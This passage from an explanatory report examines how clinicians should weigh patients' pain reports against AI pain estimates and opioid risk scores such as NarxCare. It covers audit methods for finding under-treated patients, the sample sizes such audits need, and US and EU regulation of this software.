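| Aged four: says "big hurt", model gives 3 | Act on "big" | Impossible without inventing a number | Weights probably unknown | Act on "big" | Ask in other words, watch, ask a parent |
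| Suspected of seeking drugs: says 10, model gives 2 | Accept the report | Act on 6 | Depends on the strength of the suspicion | Accept the report | Examine, and choose a safe treatment |

Every rule except averaging leads to roughly the same treatment for the clear reporter. The stoic patient benefits from the fourth and fifth rules, provided his second answer stands.

Delirium, a state of acute confusion, is common in intensive care. *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults* found that 52% of conscious patients could communicate, but 19% of these patients screened positive for delirium and could not report their pain reliably. A delirious patient's report may provide little information. If so, the chance of pain in the worked example is 24% after a negative result from the model. That is too close to the 25% threshold to be conclusive, especially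 as delirium or sedatives may also make the model less accurate. The Norwegian study recommends a trial of a painkiller when staff are in doubt, on the grounds that overestimating pain is better than underestimating it.

Whether young children can report their pain depends largely on how staff ask. According to *Pain* (2025), a guideline from the Registered Nurses' Association of Ontario, some children can report pain from the age of three or four. It suggests asking about "hurt" rather than "pain" and offering choices such as little, medium or big. From about age six, most children can rate their pain using a number or a row of faces. If a hospital let a patient's report override the model's estimate only when the patient could give a number, it would needlessly exclude many four-year-olds.

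Suspicion of drug seeking is the best reason to give a report less weight. Suppose a doctor thinks this patient is only twice as likely to report severe pain when in it as when not, rather than six times as likely. The chance of severe pain is then 57%, or 38% after the model's "no", which is still above the 25% threshold. To bring the chance below that threshold, the report would have to be almost worthless as evidence, only about 7% more likely from someone in severe pain than from someone who wasn't.

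Clinicians should also be careful about what makes them doubt a patient's report. *Pain Assessment*, a clinical reference work, gives the example of patients with an uncertain diagnosis who report pain of 10 out of 10 despite stable vital signs and a recent painkiller. Yet RNAO's guideline advises putting little emphasis on vital signs alone in critical care. It also cites research in which hospital patients who disclosed illicit drug use were far more likely to be denied pain medication.

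### Why believing the patient does not settle which drug to give

The 25% threshold applies to one treatment with one level of risk. A strong opioid has a higher threshold than paracetamol, so a doctor can be 80% sure that a patient is in severe pain and still choose a safer treatment. The overdose risk belongs in the threshold, and adjusting the estimate of pain for it as well would count it twice.

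Pain intensity alone is also a poor guide to dose, because two patients who both report an 8 may differ in kidney function, previous opioid use and what has helped before. The American Society for Pain Management Nursing's *Position Statements & Guidelines* lists a separate position statement on opioid doses based solely on pain intensity, last revised in February 2022.

Patients' preferences matter too, and they don't always want the strongest treatment. *Digital health technologies and artificial intelligence for shared decision making* reviews studies in which patients helped choose their own opioid prescriptions. In one, 50 women having caesarean sections used a tablet computer to learn about likely pain and opioid risks. They chose a median of 20 pills, half the standard 40, and few needed a refill. After a similar change for hysterectomy patients, the amount of opioid prescribed fell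 by more than 40%. Neither study was randomised and each was done at a single hospital, but the results suggest that taking patients' accounts seriously doesn't have to mean prescribing more opioids.

### What nursing guidance and the 2025 consensus recommend

Nursing guidance comes closest to the first and fifth rules. RNAO calls self-report the reference standard, consistent with the hierarchy that Herr and colleagues recommend. Even with critically ill adults, nurses should first try to get a yes or no by nod, hand squeeze or blink before relying on relatives or an observational scale.

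Such guidance is only useful if staff follow it. *Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain* found that staff on a German stroke ward assessed pain inconsistently in patients who had trouble reporting it, and that these patients' drug treatment differed from that of patients who could communicate normally. Ignoring the model's estimate for patients who can speak does not address this.

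*Expert consensus on feasibility and application of automatic pain assessment* (Cascella, Ponsiglione and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to agree on how hospitals should use pain software. The study began with a survey of 628 health professionals, nearly all in Europe. About 65% said they would use such a system, 27% said "perhaps" and 8% said they would not. Respondents thought the greatest benefit would be avoiding too much or too little pain relief for patients who have difficulty communicating.

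Twenty-six pain specialists then voted on ten statements, with 75% agreement needed for consensus. Eight passed, including these:

| Statement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Patients must know that AI is in use and what its limits are | 96.2% |
| Clinical users must have training | 96.2% |
| Developers must validate systems internally and externally, and update them | 92.3% |
| Systems should combine physiological signals, speech, facial expressions and clinical data | 84.6% |
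| Systems must estimate the level of pain, not just its presence | 76.9% |

The two that failed to reach consensus were whether the software works for both acute and chronic pain, and whether it can improve treatment. Each got 19 of 26 votes in the second round, one vote short. The experts were therefore fairly optimistic about treatment, but agreed less about it than about training or disclosure.

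None of the ten statements covers what to do when an estimate contradicts a patient. The list of inputs doesn't include self-report, although in their discussion Cascella and colleagues recommend combining patients' reports with the software's data. They also write that clinicians see these systems as an aid rather than a tool that makes decisions alone. This may rule out the mechanical versions of averaging and weighing, but it otherwise leaves all five rules open. The voters were all professionals, so the results don't show which rule patients would accept.

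### How clinicians respond to conflicting evidence

When a patient's report conflicts with other evidence, clinicians sometimes let that evidence lower their concern as well as raise it. In *Primary care providers' perspective on prescribing opioids to older adults*, 62% of those interviewed named the subjectivity of pain reports as a barrier to prescribing. Some became sceptical when a patient's behaviour didn't match their pain score. One doctor described patients who report pain of 10 out of 10 but want to discuss a toenail fungus first, and said it was hard not to judge them.

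*Medical Evidence Influence on Inpatients and Nurses Pain Ratings Agreement* found that nurses tended to rate pain higher than patients did when patients reported low pain, but strongly discounted high reports from patients on complex pain treatment. The researchers suggest that nurses took the treatment as a sign of how much pain to expect. A model's estimate could influence nurses in the same way, and could carry more authority because it is a number.

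A negative test can also count against patients. In *Thwarted credibility work and double binds in medically unexplained pain in Japan*, people with unexplained pain told interviewers that doctors wanted visible evidence, then dismissed their accounts when tests found nothing. *Pain Assessment in the Emergency Department* found that physicians' pain scores agreed only moderately with patients' own, and that many patients reported more pain than the physicians estimated. None of these studies involved a model's estimate, but they suggest that some clinicians would use a low estimate to discount a patient's report of severe pain, even if instructed not to.

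No trial appears to have given clinicians both a self-report and a model's estimate and measured which they followed when the two conflicted. The nearest is a 2026 randomised trial, *Pupillary Pain Index-Guided Postoperative Pain Therapy in ENT Surgery*, which tested using a pupil-based index to guide pain treatment after ear, nose and throat surgery. A trial of this kind can show whether using an index helps patients on average, but it does not address what a nurse does when a patient says 8 and the index is low.

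Estimates from existing devices are likely to conflict often with patients' reports. *Comparison between Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) and self-reported measures for diagnosing pain* (Baroni, Abreu and colleagues, 2022) pooled nine studies of an index derived from heart rate and found only a weak correlation with conscious patients' own ratings.

In most trials of monitors, the patient is under general anaesthesia and can't report anything, so there is no report to combine with the monitor's estimate. *Does nociception monitor-guided anesthesia affect opioid consumption?* describes one such trial, with 55 patients having major gynaecological surgery. Patients whose opioid dose was guided by measurements of their pupils received less of the drug during the operation, and 13% had persistent pain three months later, compared with 51% of the others. Fuica, Krochek and colleagues (2022), in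 *Reduced postoperative pain in patients receiving nociception monitor guided analgesia*, also report a benefit after abdominal surgery, though one of the listed affiliations is the monitor's manufacturer. These results support using monitors while patients are unconscious, but they don't justify trusting a monitor over an awake patient's report of pain.

A surgical ward could run a trial to test what happens when the report and the estimate conflict. Every patient would rate their pain and the software would estimate it, but only half of the nurses, chosen at random, would see the estimate. Researchers could then compare how quickly patients with high ratings and low estimates got relief in each group, and how much pain they reported an hour later. If these patients waited longer when nurses could see the estimate, the software would be causing under-treatment, even if its official role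 was only to assist.

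## How oversight could find under-treated patients

Hospitals usually learn about a medication error from its visible effects. If a nurse gives too much morphine, the patient's breathing slows, and staff step in and record both the dose and the emergency. Untreated pain leaves far less evidence. If software wrongly scores a patient's pain as low, she gets no painkiller, and her record looks like good care because the lack of treatment matches the low score.

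Suppose staff on a ward enter the software's output as the official pain score. Of 80 patients in severe pain, the software detects 60, and staff treat all 60. A manager who checks how many patients with recorded severe pain got relief will find 60 out of 60. The true figure is 60 out of 80, but the manager couldn't find the other 20 even by reading every pain score on the ward.

If developers later train a model on these records, it will learn to predict little pain for patients like the missing 20. Oliva (2022) warns in *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article on opioid risk scores, that such feedback loops can make a model more biased over time. Opioid scores can also reinforce themselves more directly. If a doctor stops prescribing opioids because of a patient's score and the patient finds another doctor to prescribe them, her history will show more prescribers, which can raise her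 score further.

Clinicians may not notice these errors either. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a petition arguing that radiologists would readily detect changes affecting the safety of software for reading scans. The FDA replied that nobody may know a patient's true condition until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. A missed tumour is usually discovered as it grows, but severe pain that fades after three days leaves no evidence of the error.

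The public therefore knows about harm from NarxCare largely from patients who told their stories to journalists. *Incident 172* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, relies on three press reports published between 2021 and 2024. These reports can't show how many other patients had similar experiences.

### Five steps in an audit

To find under-treated patients, a hospital needs evidence that the software has not influenced. For patients who can report their pain, an audit could work like this:

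1. Staff record the patient's self-report before anyone sees the model's estimate, and the system stores the time of each.
2. The system logs every case in which the report is high and the estimate is low, using cut-offs fixed in advance, such as a report of 7 or more and an estimate of 3 or less.
3. Auditors follow what happens to these patients, including how long they wait for relief.
4. They calculate the miss rate for each group of patients.
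5. They visit a random sample of all the patients whom the model scored as having little pain.

The order in the first step matters because a nurse who has already seen an estimate of 3 might ask "It's not too bad, is it?" and get the answer she expects. Auditors can use the time stamps to check that staff followed the order. If most self-reports are recorded a few seconds after the estimate, staff are probably asking too late or copying the number.

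The log will contain some patients whose reports were wrong, so it is a list of cases to follow up rather than a count of errors. Several later events can help to identify patients who went without relief, but each can mislead:

| What auditors track | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to pain relief | Staff acted more slowly when the estimate was low | Delays also come from short staffing |
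| Repeat reports of pain | The first response was inadequate | Patients may stop reporting when nobody responds |
| Rescue doses (extra painkiller between planned doses) | The planned treatment was too weak | A patient with no prescription can't get one |
| Return visits | The patient went home in pain | Some go to another hospital or give up |
| Complaints | The patient felt disbelieved | Very ill or frightened patients may not complain |

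Time to relief is probably the most useful of these because it is available for nearly every patient in the log. It should be measured until the patient reports feeling better, not just until the first dose, because a patient can get paracetamol after 10 minutes and still report pain of 8 out of 10 two hours later.

The log can't identify patients who said "three" because they expected nobody to believe an "eight", or patients whom nobody asked about their pain, so the fifth step includes a random sample. Auditors have to see these patients at the bedside, because reviewing the records would only repeat the software's error. They might ask patients whether they hurt now, what the pain keeps them from doing, and whether they want more relief.

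A random sample of 100 low-scored patients can detect a serious problem. If 5% of low-scored patients had severe untreated pain, the chance that the sample would include none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But finding none would not prove that the software was safe, because a rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible.

### How many patients an audit needs

Comparing miss rates between groups takes many more patients. Suppose a model misses 10% of severe pain in one group and 20% in another. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of patients needed in each group is then roughly:

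n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 patients per group. Smaller gaps require far more:

| Miss rates in the two groups | Patients in severe pain needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 |
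| 10% and 15% | 682 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |

These are only the patients in severe pain. If a fifth of a hospital's patients are in severe pain and a tenth of those belong to a minority group, the hospital has to assess about 10,000 patients to find 200 from that group who are in severe pain.

Many pain datasets are far too small to reliably reveal gaps between groups of patients. The shoulder-pain archive has 25 people, TAME Pain has 51 and PainChek's US trial had 103, few of them in severe pain. The knee X-ray study tested its model on about 207 Black participants, but not all of them had severe pain. With 50 patients per group, an audit would miss a difference between rates of 10% and 20% about seven times out of ten. A developer's finding of "no significant difference" in such a test is therefore very weak evidence that there is no gap.

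Assessing the same patients repeatedly doesn't solve the problem. If auditors assess 200 patients five times each and each patient's results have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 assessments provide about as much information as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 333 independent ones. Hospitals would do better to pool their results. Ten hospitals with 20 suitable patients each could reach 200 together if they used the same software version, the same cut-offs and the same way of asking about pain.

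### Silent trials, identity swaps and appeals

In a silent trial, the model estimates real patients' pain, but staff don't see the estimates. The hospital can compare them with its own patients' self-reports before the software can affect anyone's treatment. The records from this period are also free of the self-confirming error because the estimates don't influence care.

A silent trial also gives the audit a baseline. For example, among patients who report at least 7, those with a low estimate might wait 50 minutes for relief during the trial, while those with a high estimate wait 40. The software can't have caused this 10-minute gap, because nurses can't yet see the estimates. Nurses may respond faster to visible grimaces, which also raise the estimate. If the waits become 70 and 35 minutes once nurses can see the estimates, the gap has grown by 25 minutes, and the software is the likely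 reason unless something else changed at the same time.

The silent trial alone can't predict that increase, because it doesn't test how people react to a number. It also becomes outdated when the developer updates the model or the hospital changes its procedures. Hospitals also need to settle an ethical problem before the trial starts. The software may give a high estimate for an untreated patient, and staff might have checked on her if they had been able to see it. An auditor outside the care team could review such cases every day, although any intervention would slightly alter the baseline.

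Identity-swap tests, which change only the patient's stated identity, cost much less to run. Researchers can run thousands of them before a model reaches a hospital. But a model that under-treats everyone equally will pass, and so will one that treats homeless patients worse only because their real notes contain more wording that expresses doubt. Race is not an input to NarxCare, so swapping a patient's race would never change the score, even if the software wrongly flagged more patients of one race because of differences in their prescription histories.

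Patient appeals can reveal facts that neither method would find. Kathryn, the patient in WIRED's article, could have told a reviewer that some of the prescriptions under her name were for her dogs. Such appeals are currently difficult. In *Hidden Formulas, High Stakes* (2025), a Medscape article, Beverly Schechtman of the Doctor Patient Forum, a patients' organisation, says that patients have no way to see, challenge or correct their scores. Asking the state to correct the prescription records helps only if the records are wrong.

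An appeal about pain also has to be quick, because a committee's reply in three weeks won't help someone who is in pain tonight. On a ward, the patient could ask for a second clinician, who hasn't seen the estimate, to assess her within an hour, and staff would continue safe treatment in the meantime. To appeal an opioid score, the patient would need to know that the score affected the decision, see which prescriptions raised it and be able to add an explanation that later doctors would see.

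There could be many errors but few appeals, because patients who don't know that software scored them can't appeal, and those who fear being labeled "drug-seeking" may decide not to. Auditors should compare the number of appeals from each group with the number of cases in which patients in that group reported high pain but the software estimated low pain. If one group has a third of those cases but makes a twentieth of the appeals, the appeals procedure is probably failing that group.

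| Method | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Local accuracy and a baseline for waiting times | How staff react to the estimate |
| Identity-swap test | Whether stated identity alone changes the output | Equal under-treatment and differences in real records |
| Patient appeal | Facts and explanations missing from the record | Patients who don't know, can't ask or are afraid to |

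### Checking patients who cannot report

A newborn or a resident with advanced dementia cannot give a self-report for the log, so the hospital or nursing home has to create another source of evidence.

A simple first step is to list patients with a low pain score and an obvious reason to be in pain, such as a recent operation, a fracture or severe arthritis. Nursing guidance already allows staff to assume that some procedures hurt. Someone who scores "no pain" the day after hip surgery may have had good pain relief, but if the record shows no pain relief was given, a nurse should examine the patient promptly.

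Staff can then test the low score with a trial of pain relief. If a resident who resisted washing allows it after a safe dose of paracetamol, the score was probably wrong. If nothing changes, she may still be in pain, because paracetamol doesn't relieve every kind. Staff who know she has had a painkiller may also see an improvement because they expect one.

To estimate how often the software misses pain, researchers could make this test more rigorous. In an invented example, they randomly give 100 low-scored residents with painful conditions either paracetamol or a placebo, with consent from each resident's legal representative. The carers don't know who gets which. If 20 of the 50 given paracetamol improve, compared with 10 of the 50 given the placebo, the drug relieved pain in roughly a fifth of the residents the software had scored as comfortable. Any resident with clear signs of pain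 would get treatment regardless of their group. The carers should look at sleep, appetite and willingness to move as well as grimaces and groans, because a resident who already lies still and silent can't show relief by grimacing or groaning less.

Relatives can provide a different check because they know how the person behaved before the illness. Staff should ask for their view before showing them the score and log any disagreement, as they would for a self-report. The 2026 survey of dementia care found that staff had explicitly asked fewer than a quarter of family and other informal carers to report behaviour related to pain, so many homes could start by asking. Relatives can be wrong too. A home that relied on them would also miss more errors among residents with few or no visitors, so the random sample should include extra residents who have none.

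### Why adverse-event reports miss untreated pain

US law doesn't require an audit of this kind. When the FDA allowed PainChek onto the market, it set special controls on testing and labelling. Under the FDA's medical device reporting rules (21 CFR part 803), the manufacturer, like other device makers, must also report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report such deaths and serious injuries too, but doctors' offices are exempt.

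The rules can cover harm caused by inaction. If an app's "no pain" result led staff to overlook a broken hip and the resident lost the ability to walk, the home would probably have to report it. But an injury counts as serious only if it threatens life, causes permanent damage or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage, so a week of severe pain that leaves no lasting injury will usually not qualify.

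A score that is too low may not count as a malfunction. PainChek publishes how often its scores disagree with the Abbey scale, so the company could regard an individual miss as normal performance. Nurses, patients and relatives can voluntarily report problems with any device to the FDA, but they first have to realise the score was wrong. Voluntary reports also can't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported.

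### The US rule on discriminatory tools

A civil rights regulation comes closer to requiring hospitals to look for unequal errors. Under 45 CFR 92.210, organisations that receive federal health funding must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools" (eCFR, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, 2024). The definition covers any tool used to support clinical decisions, automated or not, so it could include a pain app, an opioid score or a paper checklist.

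Since May 2025, these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down other parts of the same regulation to the extent that they covered gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published in June, confirms that the rest of the regulation, which includes this rule, remains in force.

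The duty to search for risky tools has a large gap because it depends on a tool's inputs rather than its errors. It probably covers a language model given notes that include "45-year-old Black woman". It may not cover NarxCare, since Bamboo Health says the tool doesn't use race, although Cochran's study found more false alarms among people who were disabled or in severe pain. It also may not cover facial software that receives only an image, even if the software misses Black faces more often than white ones. The general ban on discrimination still applies to both tools, but a hospital that never compares miss rates between groups is unlikely to discover a violation.

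Homelessness and poverty are not on the list of protected characteristics. A hospital could therefore comply and still use a language model that treats homeless patients differently, unless the difference amounted to discrimination by race or disability.

The rule has some force against hospitals because patients can complain to the department's Office for Civil Rights, which can investigate and ultimately begin proceedings to withdraw federal funds. But a patient with a low pain score can rarely tell whether the software treats other people differently, so the office would need figures comparing groups of patients, which only the hospital or the developer can produce.

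### Why opioid risk scores have escaped device review

PainChek went through FDA review, but NarxCare, which many more American clinicians use, has not. The difference comes largely from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, in which Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, explains that such software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

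- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
- It works with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, without replacing the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

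Software that estimates pain from an X-ray or a clinical photograph of a face fails the first criterion. A pain model that uses written notes could pass it, as could an opioid score calculated from prescription records. Exemption depends partly on the type of input, although a wrong opioid score can do as much harm as a wrong pain estimate from a photograph.

Bamboo Health told Medscape that NarxCare "falls within the exclusion from FDA oversight". Critics dispute this, mainly because of the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends that developers describe the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language, even if the software is proprietary. Bamboo Health now publishes the inputs to its scores and some accuracy figures. A doctor can see the prescriptions behind a score, but probably can't work out why they produce that score or how often such a score is wrong.

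The FDA's position has changed several times. Its 2019 draft guidance said it would focus oversight on software that detects signs of opioid addiction from unexplained inputs. The 2022 guidance treated any risk score for a specific disease as failing the third criterion. The FDA dropped that statement in January 2026 (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). It still doesn't consider such scores exempt, but it has chosen not to enforce the rules against some of them. Its examples include a score for future cardiovascular risk, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

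Whether the same leniency covers an overdose score is open to interpretation. A score that estimates long-term risk from ordinary records resembles the cardiovascular example, so it is more likely to avoid review now than in 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger, who write for a law firm's blog, generally welcome lighter regulation of low-risk software but warn that risk scores may endanger patients without proper validation.

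Patients' advocates have twice asked the FDA to act. In 2023, the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the agency to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and remove it from the market, according to Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). The FDA rejected the petition that July as "not within the scope" of the process, since a petition can't compel enforcement, according to Anson's *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market*. The decision was procedural and made no finding that NarxCare was safe or exempt. According to Inside Health Policy, the FDA said it would look into the matter anyway.

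The Doctor Patient Forum tried again in 2025 with a petition asking the FDA to review whether NarxCare is a device, issue clear rules for risk scores and make companies disclose their methods. By May, the petition had attracted more than 1,000 comments. Haddadan (2026) writes in *AI in pain assessment* that when tools are left outside FDA review, clinicians and health systems may have to judge for themselves whether the tools are safe and effective.

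### Oliva's proposal to regulate the scores

Oliva argues that the FDA already has the power to regulate opioid risk scores and should use it. The legal definition of a device includes products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Oliva considers NarxCare ineligible for the Cures Act's software exemption because clinicians can't independently review a proprietary algorithm. Even if Bamboo Health fully explained the algorithm, the Act would let the government regulate exempt software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The 2026 guidance confirms this power, but to use it the government must give notice, allow comment and issue a final order.

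Once the FDA took charge, an international framework for medical software would require the company to show that the score has a valid link to the condition it is meant to detect, that the software turns its data into accurate and reliable results, and that using those results achieves the intended purpose in real patients. Oliva expects NarxCare to fail on all three.

That prediction seems too strong for the first question, because in Bamboo Health's test data people with very high scores died of overdoses about four times as often as people with low ones. It is more convincing for the third question. Oliva cites Kilby's reconstruction of such a score, in which the effect on addiction did not depend on a patient's score when prescribing fell for everyone. Kilby's results suggest that moving prescriptions from people with high scores to people with low scores might even increase addiction.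 A score can therefore predict who is at risk without identifying who would be better off with fewer opioids.

Oliva also considers lawsuits against hospitals, doctors and the company, under disability law or for negligence, but prefers FDA oversight because the agency could deal with the software systematically. A lawsuit helps only after a patient has been harmed and can prove what caused the harm. Patients who don't know that a score influenced their treatment are unlikely to sue.

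There are several arguments against the proposal:

- Congress deliberately exempted some decision-support software. In 2022, Senator Bill Cassidy accused the FDA of trying to expand its authority over such products without identifying safety concerns to justify it.
- Regulation could discourage useful features. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has argued that companies may limit what their AI tools can do to avoid having them classed as devices, and wants Congress to create a more modern system.
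- Some of Oliva's factual claims are in dispute. Oliva lists criminal history, sexual trauma and distance travelled among NarxCare's inputs, but the company's published inputs include none of them.
- FDA review doesn't guarantee that a test works. RAPS (2024), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reported that experts had criticised the FDA for approving AvertD, a genetic test for the risk of opioid addiction. They said that geneticists had evaluated a similar method and found it a poor indicator of genetic risk. The manufacturer replied that a blinded study at several centres had validated the test.

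Oliva's plan doesn't solve a problem raised by Cassidy's objection. The FDA would need evidence of serious harm to regulate software that is now exempt, and untreated pain is hard to find in the records. An audit that followed patients with high pain reports and high opioid scores could supply some of that evidence. Without such evidence, both sides have to argue from individual cases and studies of accuracy.

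Device review would still help if it made Bamboo Health test its scores on realistic populations and publish error rates by group. Independent publication could do part of this without a change in the law, and the American Medical Association has encouraged the company to submit its algorithms to peer review. Neither approach would show whether wrongly flagged patients were left in pain, unless the FDA or the researchers specifically asked for pain outcomes.

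### European rules and their dates

The European Union's AI Act treats pain detection differently from emotion recognition. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, excludes physical states such as pain or fatigue from emotion recognition. The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools therefore does not cover pain detection, and neither does the separate listing of emotion recognition as high-risk. The distinction is awkward because the IASP defines pain as a sensory and emotional experience. An employer's camera system that claimed to detect both pain and distress might or might not count as emotion recognition.

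Most medical pain software can be high-risk for another reason. The Act treats AI as high-risk in products that need an independent safety assessment under EU product law, and medical-device law requires one for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. Their systems will also have to keep logs automatically, though the Act doesn't require these logs to include a patient's self-report.

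These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them and set the following dates:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify which duties may be relaxed where product law already gives equal protection |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage |
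| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*, a legal commentary, also gives August 2028 as the date for AI-enabled medical devices. The rules could change again before then. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise medical-device law and amend the list of product laws that the AI Act relies on.

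A company that lawfully sells a high-risk pain app in the EU before August 2028 can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the app's design. The 2030 deadline applies only to systems intended for public authorities. A nursing home that wants a bias check before then would have to ask for one in its purchase contract.

Existing medical-device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. Unlike the US rules, it counts a temporary serious deterioration in a patient's health as a serious incident, so prolonged severe pain is more likely to qualify. But a manufacturer could argue that the patient was in pain before the software scored her, so her health did not deteriorate.

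EU privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity and health. In its most useful change for audits, the 2026 regulation allows developers and hospitals to process such data, under strict safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. A hospital may therefore be able to compare miss rates between ethnic groups, as long as less sensitive data would not be enough and it deletes the data afterwards. The regulation does not require hospitals to do this.
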